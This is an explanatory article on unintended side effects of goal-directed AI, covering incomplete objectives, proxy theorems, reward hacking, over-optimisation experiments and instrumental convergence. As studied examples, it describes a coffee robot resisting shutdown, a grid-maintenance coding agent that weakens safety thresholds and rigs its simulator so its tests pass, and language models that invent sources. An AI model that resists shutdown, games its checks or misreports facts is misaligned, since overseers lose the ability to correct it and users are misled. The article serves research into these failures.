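# Side effects of goal-directed AI actions and whether they can be avoided

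## What counts as a side effect, and what avoiding one would mean

In AI research, a side effect is a change that a system causes while pursuing a goal and that nobody asked for. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over because going round it would take longer. This is not a malfunction, since the robot has done well by the only measure it has. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out sockets or damage walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption.

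One response is that the designer made a mistake, and that a better objective or more care would have saved the vase. Another is that anything that acts on the world changes more of it than it aims to. Both can be right, since every action may have further effects without every action having harmful ones. Whether side effects are avoidable depends a good deal on whether the term covers all further effects or only the harmful ones.

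The example comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (the system that acts) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one step to the left. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each state. Under an optimal policy, the agent's expected reward is as high as possible. The specified objective is the goal, reward function or instruction the designer supplied, which may leave out much of what the designer cares about.

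*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) formalizes a version of the vase room. The reward of a state *s* is *r*(*s*) = θᵀ*f*(*s*), where *f*(*s*) lists measurable features of the state and θ gives each feature a weight. The features include the number of broken vases, whether the robot is standing on a carpet, and which door it has reached. Alice, the robot's user, asks it to go to the purple door and forgets about the vases, so the door has a positive weight and broken vases have a weight of zero. A room with a broken vase therefore gets the same reward as the same room with the vase intact.

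### Defining the term

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect of a plan as any real-world change that executing the plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. They warn that this may not match everyday use. The definition covers both welcome and unwelcome changes, including those that the agent's own model of the world fails to predict.

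*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives a more formal version using fluents, which are facts that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "the vase is whole". A fluent is a side effect of a plan if it was false at the start and is true at the end, or the reverse, and the change was not part of the goal. This comparison is enough in simple planning problems where nothing changes except through the plan. In a room where people come and go, someone must also work out which changes the agent caused. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for side effects, says that a full account would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, and instead uses a rough measure that agrees with human intuition.

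A side effect can also be non-physical. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2022) call unintended changes to what agents know or believe "epistemic side effects".

Other writers use a term that implies disapproval. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) covers only "negative side effects", the undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. The word "negative" is worth keeping, because if "side effect" alone meant an undesired effect, side effects would be bad by definition.

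The same task can have harmful, harmless or beneficial side effects, depending on how it is done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions that yield the same product. One reaction gives off harmless oxygen, and another gives off something toxic. If the system also found a way to lock away carbon dioxide at no cost while it worked, that would be a good side effect. Amodei and colleagues write that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it.

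They do expect side effects to be bad on average. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil something than improve it. Shah and colleagues make the same observation about the vase room, where the vases are intact because Alice has been walking round them. The argument is reasonable for typical disturbances in places that people look after, but it gives no reason to think that any particular change is harmful. It is also weaker where nobody arranged the surroundings or where people would like them to be different.

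### Damage done while learning

A robot can also break things because it has not finished learning. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Even if the designer has penalised this, the robot learns of the penalty by incurring it. Researchers treat such accidents separately, as problems of safe exploration.

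Lindner and colleagues separate side effects from other damage by asking whether the damage would still happen if an oracle gave the agent an optimal policy for its existing reward function. If the reward function penalises putting wet mops in outlets heavily enough, a robot following the optimal policy would keep the mop out of the outlet. But if the reward function gives no weight to a vase in the robot's path, the robot would still break it, and more training would only make it do so more reliably.

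The test is good at finding faults in a reward function, but it misses some side effects that the broader definition includes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped because seagulls standing in the street would not move. The cars' objective of not running into obstacles was what their users wanted, but their software lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds. Developers later added it. An optimal policy would presumably have edged forward from the start, so the reward was not faulty, even though nobody had asked for the standstill.

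### The frame problem

Omissions like forgetting the vase have a long history in AI. The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of stating in logic what an action does without also having to state everything it does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two formulae, one stating that painting an object gives it a new colour and the other that moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The object is now blue and in the garden, but the formulae imply only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

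The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms", statements such as "moving an object leaves its colour as it was". Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a hundred actions and a thousand properties would need almost 100,000 of these statements, nearly all too obvious for anyone to think of writing down. Logicians avoided this with a default, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Making the default work in formal logic took many years, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. The wider problem of telling which consequences of an action are relevant is still open. For example, a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard also moves any spoon in the cup.

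Shah and colleagues extend the problem from descriptions to rewards, arguing that a designer must specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". Lindner and colleagues therefore divide the reward into one part for the task and another for how to treat the environment whatever the task is. Designers get the first part roughly right because the task is why they are building the agent, but the second part has to cover everything else that could happen.

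The logicians' solution does not automatically carry over to reward functions. A description of the world can treat any property it leaves out as unchanged, but a reward function gives an omitted property a weight of zero, so the agent can change it in any direction without affecting the reward. Better prediction doesn't fix this, because a robot can predict that the vase will break and still have nothing in its reward function that counts against breaking it. Impact penalties, which reduce the reward according to how much the agent changes, are an attempt to give reward functions a default that favors leaving things as they are.

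### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

An agent may intend an effect that its goal leaves out. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a precise test for whether an effect is intended. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

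In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage 4 and Alice's car 0. Setting the fire gains him 6, and doing nothing gains him 0. If he were guaranteed the payout whatever he did, doing nothing would gain him 10 and he would no longer prefer the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed whatever he did, doing nothing would still gain him 0 and he would still prefer the fire, so he foresaw the car's destruction but did not intend it.

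In general form, and leaving aside the provision that Ward and colleagues make for chance circumstances, let π be the policy the agent chose, π̂ an alternative, *U* the agent's utility and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intended *Y* if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it]

and if no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The second condition keeps out hangers-on. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits; she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. All three benefits together make up her reason. The mailing list drops out, because the inequality holds without it.

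By this test, the robot did not intend to break the vase, as expected. If the vase were certain to break anyway, the robot would still take the shorter route. The test does count means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, to operate the espresso machine and, in the example of Ward and colleagues, to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. Nobody specified the resistance, so it is a side effect in the sense used here, even though the robot intends it. Ward and colleagues themselves use "side effect" only for unintended effects.

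Unforeseen effects are those missing from the agent's own model of what its action will cause, and by this test an agent cannot intend them. For example, Louis is on his way to murder his uncle when he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death. Intent in this sense does not settle blame. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain by-products of what a person directly intends, and under that notion Bob has no excuse about the car.

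Ward and colleagues turn the test into an experiment for artificial agents, in which they fix the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. They apply it to earlier results from the video game CoinRun, in which researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, which suggests that it had not been going there to get the coin. A trial with the language model GPT-4 is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how, but it may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Interpreting the experiment therefore depends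 on the observer's guess about how the agent represents its situation.

### Three readings of "avoidable"

On the strictest reading, avoiding side effects means having no effects beyond the goal. This is impossible for anything that acts in the physical world, since even a robot that steers around a vase wears down the carpet and stirs the air. The problem is worse if every describable change counts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so switching the fridge on or off changes every particle. Even for simple planning problems, Klassen and colleagues define a "fluent-preserving" plan as one for which no other plan has strictly fewer side effects, so such a plan can still have many.

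A second reading requires only that there be no harmful effects. The robot with the box can meet this requirement by taking the longer route, but harm is harder to avoid in other tasks. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. They call the splashing unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles, though the car could avoid it by not making the trip. Whether a task can be done without harm also depends on whose harm counts. An online AI textbook, in artint.info's *13.10 Social Impact*, describes a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid running over ants when it delivers outdoors. If harm to ants counts, the robot may be unable to do its job harmlessly.

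On the third reading, avoiding a side effect means keeping harm below a level people accept. Amodei and colleagues leave room for this when they describe the ideal outcome as one that would "prevent or at least bound" incidental harm. People judge most machinery this way, but the difficulty then is deciding who must accept the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that users who learn of a side effect and recognise that it is unavoidable may knowingly keep the system as it is, and that in such a case one cannot say that the system's objective conflicts with its user's values. That seems right for the user, but the pedestrian who gets splashed is not the user and has not accepted the harm.

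The puddles and the vase also differ in the source of the side effect. A side effect is contingent if a better objective, better knowledge or more care would have prevented it, and structural if it follows from pursuing that kind of end in that kind of world, however careful the designer is. The broken vase and the standstill in Boston were contingent. Displaced air is structural but harms nobody, so the existence of structural side effects doesn't show that any of them must be harmful. Whether a side effect counts as structural depends on how narrowly one describes the end. The crushed ants are structural if the end is to deliver coffee on wheels across a lawn, but if the end is simply to deliver coffee, a designer could have used the paved path or a drone. Even the puddles are hard to classify, because a car that slows down splashes people less, and the reason not to slow down is a preference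 for arriving sooner.

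## How an incomplete objective does damage

Leaving vases out of the reward function leads the robot in the vase room to break one, even though it earns nothing by doing so. The vase stands on the shortest path, and going around it would delay the delivery. If the detour were just as quick, the robot would earn the same reward on either route.

Suppose a designer cares about two things and has 100 units of money or staff time to divide between them. If *a* units go to the first and *b* to the second, the true value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less value than the unit before. The designer rewards a system for *a* alone.

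| *a* (the reward) | *b* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The system can raise its reward only by moving units from *b* to *a*. At first this suits the designer, because *a* is scarce and *b* is plentiful. Starting from *a* = 20, the first unit moved adds 0.11 to the value through *a* and subtracts 0.06 through *b*. At *a* = 50 the gain and the loss are equal. After that every move lowers the value, and by *a* = 80 it is back where it started. The last unit adds 0.05 and subtracts 1. The reward goes up by one for each unit moved, so it does not show where the system should have stopped. A designer who tested the system only up to *a* = 50 would have seen reward and value rise together.

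Now suppose *a* and *b* have separate budgets and so do not compete. The system raises *a* from 20 to 100, *b* stays at 80, and the value rises from 13.4 to 18.9. The objective is as incomplete as before, but in this case it does no damage. It still does not protect *b*, since a system that accidentally wasted all 80 units of *b* would lose no reward.

### A model with many attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A state of the world *s* has *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. The possible states are those that satisfy the constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute *k* has a minimum value *m*ₖ.

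The person gives a robot a proxy, meaning a stand-in objective, that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot does this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer rewards only the sum of revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system maximizes its reward with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for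 the others, which gives a total utility of 14.1. An even split of 5 each would give 20. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the system from a starting state with high diversity and well-being, utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Rewarding any of the other pairs of attributes they tried also ended in a loss of utility.

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these attributes slightly, use the room this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final. This is why *b* ends at zero in the square-root example. They add that such a final state need not be bad, since a person might be able to tolerate the minimum.

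The second theorem gives the conditions under which the end state is as bad as one likes. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low, and consider the states that are possible and worth at least *u*:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

Suppose this set is compact for every *u*. Then for any *u*, any continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold *B* such that if *m*ₖ is below *B*, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

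Compact means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. This condition fails if the attributes are perfect substitutes. Suppose the value of a division were *a* + *b* instead of the sum of the square roots. Every way of dividing the 100 units would then be worth 100, and a system that moved all of them to *a* would not harm the designer, even though the objective omits *b* and the two compete. The damage therefore also requires that trading one attribute for another eventually reduces the total value.

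Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with what they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows, *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and ∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ stays above a fixed positive number. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

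The requirement about the minimum matters just as much. In the square-root example, *b* cannot go below zero, so the value cannot go below 10, and a designer who started from *a* = 0 would end up no worse off. Suppose instead that the value is −e^(−*a*) − e^(−*b*), that *a* + *b* cannot exceed 0, and that both start at 0, where the value is −2. If *b* can fall to −5, a system that maximises *a* lowers the value to about −148. If *b* can fall to −10, the value ends near −22,000. The harm the theorem predicts therefore depends on how far the neglected thing can fall. Many neglected things have a minimum; a robot can't break more vases than the room contains, for example. But a minimum only limits the damage, and for something like a person's health, even the minimum is terrible.

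### Two remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy agrees with the person's utility whenever those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the square-root example, however, this remedy prevents improvement as well as harm. With *b* fixed at 80 and all 100 units already in use, *a* has to stay at 20, so utility cannot rise to 14.1. Holding attributes fixed allows progress only if some resources are idle or the objective mentions several attributes that the robot can trade against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it would be hard to build a robot that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Impact penalties are attempts to approximate this remedy.

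Another remedy is to change the objective while the robot is working. At regular intervals, the person inspects the world and either gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because between inspections the robot could destroy a huge amount of some attribute the proxy omits in return for a tiny gain in the proxy. The person can guarantee no loss only by switching the robot off immediately.

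Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming an "efficient" robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to raise the ones in the proxy. The person should then put the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. Close enough to the current state, any gain an efficient robot makes in this proxy also raises utility. The person chooses again as the state changes, and utility keeps improving until the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy is as sensitive as those inside it. In the example, the designer would reward *a* at the start and stop the system at *a* = 50, the best possible division.

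The robot must also move slowly enough for the person to keep up, and it must not interfere with the person's changes to its objective. To choose the most sensitive attributes, the person has to know what matters most at the moment, including things that are hard to measure. The proof does not cover how the person would know this. In the recommendation example, the designer left out community well-being because it was hard to measure, and for the same reason might not notice when it had become the most urgent concern.

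Combining both remedies makes the process converge on the best possible state, provided that *U* is concave and *C* is convex. At each step, the proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, so the robot trades one for the other while everything else stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this requires the assumptions of both methods, each of which is hard to satisfy in practice.

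### When nobody can exploit a proxy

Some omissions are harmless even when the omitted thing matters. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which ones. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are a policy's expected total reward under each function. If one function is the true reward and the other the proxy, this means that someone could switch to a policy with a higher proxy score and get a worse result. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable.

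Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values at 1 each. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Roughly, leaving details out is safe as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing included. Even the hackable proxy does harm only if the robot lacks time to clean all three rooms, since otherwise it can clean the attic without neglecting the other two.

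The proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable only if the robot must either clean a room or not. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which on average scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens once the set of policies is rich enough. Their main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all the policies that differ from it by small changes in action probabilities (an open set). On such a set, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies differently from the true reward, unless one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score.

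A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward function. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies, and policies further along it earn more expected reward. If two reward functions define different directions, some change in the frequencies raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies has room for a small change in any direction, including this one.

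The theorem assumes almost nothing about the environment, but it covers so many policies that it reveals little about any particular system. It shows that a misranked pair exists somewhere among infinitely many policies, but training passes through only a small number of them and may never come near that pair. The difference in value may also be tiny, and hackability counts harmless pairs as well as harmful ones. Skalse and colleagues worry much less about complex behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value than about the reverse, because training is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They do worry about simple behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward. They call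 their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

The theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose proxy score is within any fixed distance of the best, however small, so the misranked pairs cannot in general be dismissed as bad policies that no trained system would adopt. Limiting the choice to a finite set of policies does help. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward and any such set, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not merely reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which holds only if the policies' action frequencies do not lie on a single straight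 line. It also proves that similar misrankings are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies when an agent has the right reward but a wrong model of the world. For such agents, even a finite set gives no general guarantee that misrankings can be avoided.

Skalse and colleagues consider a designer who rewards a system only for washing dishes and omits everything else people value. If that reward is treated as a proxy for all those values, it is hackable with respect to them, meaning that a change in the system's behavior could increase the reward while serving those values less well. They recommend using learned reward functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

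### Omitted values and gamed measures

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People apply it to two different failures. One is omission, where the measure stays accurate but something unmeasured suffers. In the square-root example, *a* does rise to 100, and the loss falls on *b*. Similarly, a teacher whose pay depends on mathematics results might drop music lessons to make time for more mathematics. The other failure is gaming, where the measure rises but the thing it was supposed to track does not, as when the teacher leaks the exam questions.

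Among the many examples of gaming in AI, Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course, and a robot that appeared to grasp an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a coding agent whose goal of maximising test coverage leads to tests that run every line of a program without testing its logic. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a reward based on surface features of its answers and no penalty for abstaining. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to an answer.

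The two failures need different repairs. The owner of the box-moving robot can fix the omission by adding a penalty for broken vases, provided someone thinks to include it. The boat's designer needs a reward that tracks progress in the race, which adding terms for other values would not provide. Omission is also the more direct source of side effects, because the system completes its task but damages something else in the process. A system that games its measure fails at the task itself, though it may also cause side effects.

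A single system can both cause side effects and game its objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which does reduce outages but also reduces a safety margin that the reward omits. It then games the tests by altering the simulator so that its code keeps passing.

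Economists studied the first kind of failure long before AI researchers did. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that agents skew their effort towards measurable tasks. Effort is the shared resource in their result, just as time and floor space are in the robot example.

Whether heavy optimisation of a flawed measure does harm depends partly on how the measure's errors are distributed. When a system picks the highest-scoring of many options, that option may have scored well because it is good or because the measure is wrong about it. If extreme errors are much more common than extremely good options, the top scores will mostly result from errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct such a case, in which over-optimisation occurs even though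 the goal and the error are not independent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues, without measuring the errors, that large ones are a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between proxy and goal can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves unconstrained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that these mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes the result worse.

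### Experiments with language models

Researchers can observe over-optimisation directly in language models. Developers often train such a model against a reward model, a second model that has learned to score answers from comparisons between pairs of answers. Experimenters need to know the true reward to measure how optimisation affects it, so they use a large "gold" reward model in its place and train a smaller proxy on the gold model's judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in 2023 and found that as they optimised harder against the proxy, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of *K*, a measure of how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and later fell.

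Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward from *M* comparisons cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

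They tested the role of *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of *N*, and varied *N* to find where the gold reward peaked. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. With 500 times as many comparisons, √(log *M*) increases by only about 40 per cent. More data therefore postpones the point at which optimisation goes too far, but a large postponement requires a very large increase in data.

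Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, looked at what a model does to earn reward that its answers do not deserve. They trained small models from two families, Qwen and Llama, by reinforcement learning against proxies built from the same two families. A pair of larger reward models supplied the gold reward. Each run lasted 600 steps and included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The experimenters then calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match:

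1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward)

This share was between 41 and 66 per cent, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. The gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing, and fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this small fall to the penalty on moving away. When the penalty was loosened in one exploratory run, the reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under tighter penalties.

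Training shifted the models' answers towards what each proxy scored highly. Neither proxy's scores distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained against it learned to explain how to look up a fact instead of stating it. After this training, the Qwen model answered 21 per cent of factual questions correctly, down from 41, and the Llama model answered 2 per cent correctly, down from 35.

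Another result fits the case in which *a* and *b* do not compete. Before training, the models often agreed with a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The gold reward penalized this heavily and the proxies hardly at all. Yet the tendency stayed close to its starting level in every run, because agreeing with the user's mistakes earned no extra proxy reward and so training did not push the models towards it. Training therefore did not harm the omitted value further, but it did not improve it either.

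The models in these experiments had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and other models produced the "true" reward. The experiments show that the mechanism operates in real training and that an ordinary penalty can keep the loss small. They do not show whether a penalty would also keep it small for much more capable systems, or for harms outside the text of an answer.

### How strong the optimisation has to be

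Marklund and colleagues take up the extreme case, an agent capable enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it has. They compare it with a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there, useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function and do far more harm. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines, and they calculate how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to stay above it:

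information ≥ (1 / *p*) · *D*

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* grows as the results of optimising an arbitrary objective get worse relative to the threshold. To take invented numbers, if the threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, then a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, which is not much. Marklund and colleagues believe realistic cases would require far more, because describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

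The weak point is their assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns how bad it is to break a red vase learns nothing about breaking a blue one. They also analyse a version in which lessons carry over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and argue that the agent would still need a prohibitive amount of information. Human preferences seem to be much more patterned than that, and an agent that could learn the pattern would need less information than the bound suggests.

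The same model has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy can contain, some proxy will do better than the harmless baseline when optimised to some limited degree, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. In the square-root example, too, rewarding *a* alone was an improvement until *a* reached 50.

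Sufficiently strong optimisation will sacrifice a value that is missing from the objective, competes with the values included in it and becomes more precious as it gets scarcer. Under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this happens whichever attributes the designer selects and however the robot pursues them, so a different incomplete proxy only changes which values suffer. But each condition can fail. Alice could have mentioned the vases, and in a small enough setting a designer may be able to list everything that matters. In a wider room, the robot could reach the door without going near the vases. A designer can also stop the optimisation early or keep the system close to behaviour that people have already checked, though this gives up whatever good the stronger optimisation would have done.

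## Purposes carried out through causes

Even if a designer listed everything that matters, the robot would still have to move the box with wheels and motors, which have other effects. The wheels wear down the carpet, the motors give off heat, and the robot draws electricity that something else could have used. A better reward function could make the robot weigh these effects, but it could not eliminate all of them.

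Some side effects are steps the task requires, such as drawing electricity. Others, such as wear on a carpet, only accompany the means a robot happens to use. Philosophers since Aristotle have studied how purposes work through causes, usually under the name of teleology, and their accounts help separate the effects that come with any purposeful action from those that a different choice would prevent.

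### What an end requires

Aristotle called a thing hypothetically necessary if some end cannot come about without it. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) gives the example of a house. Bricks and beams do not have to form a wall, but anyone who wants a house needs them in a certain arrangement. Similarly, a bed has to be stable and roughly level because people will sleep on it, although wood itself does not have to be either. Absolute necessity, by contrast, comes from what a thing is and does not depend on anyone's purpose.

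Other side effects are accidents. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and repays him. Both had reasons for being at the market, so the meeting had causes, but neither went there to meet the other. The repayment is a welcome side effect of the shopping trip. Someone who knew only that the man wanted vegetables could have predicted that he would need money or something to barter, but not that he would be repaid.

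Fourie applies both ideas to AI systems, which count as artefacts in Aristotle's scheme because their ends come from the people who design, train and use them. If training rewards a system for planning far ahead and the system then runs where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become hypothetically necessary even though no designer asked for it. The aims of the training process, the company and the user can also combine to require a step that none of them would require alone. Other behaviour arises more as the repayment did, when the training data, a user's request and some feature of the infrastructure combine by chance.

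Instrumental goals are things a system pursues because they help it reach another goal. Fourie concludes that people cannot remove them the way a programmer removes a bug. Fourie sees them as features of complex artefacts and argues that people should manage them by shaping the ends, limits and surroundings of AI systems.

A house can be built of timber or stone instead of brick. Every house needs something to hold up the roof, but we can infer very little from that about whose forest or clay pit will be damaged. Similarly, a robot fetching coffee needs power until it arrives, whatever method it uses, but it doesn't need to own a power station.

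Managing instrumental goals can include eliminating some of them, even though others will always remain. Whether a goal is hypothetically necessary depends on the end, the surroundings and the time available, so changing any of these can remove the necessity. Fourie suggests shortening the periods over which systems plan, which would give them less need to acquire resources or preserve themselves.

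### Means that serve almost any end

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some means are useful for a wide range of goals. Whether an agent wants to fetch coffee or prove theorems, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means, a claim now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. These pursuits are side effects that the agent intends, like the coffee robot's resistance to being switched off.

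Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds several claims of very different strength behind the thesis:

- Goal realization: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many goals and in many situations.
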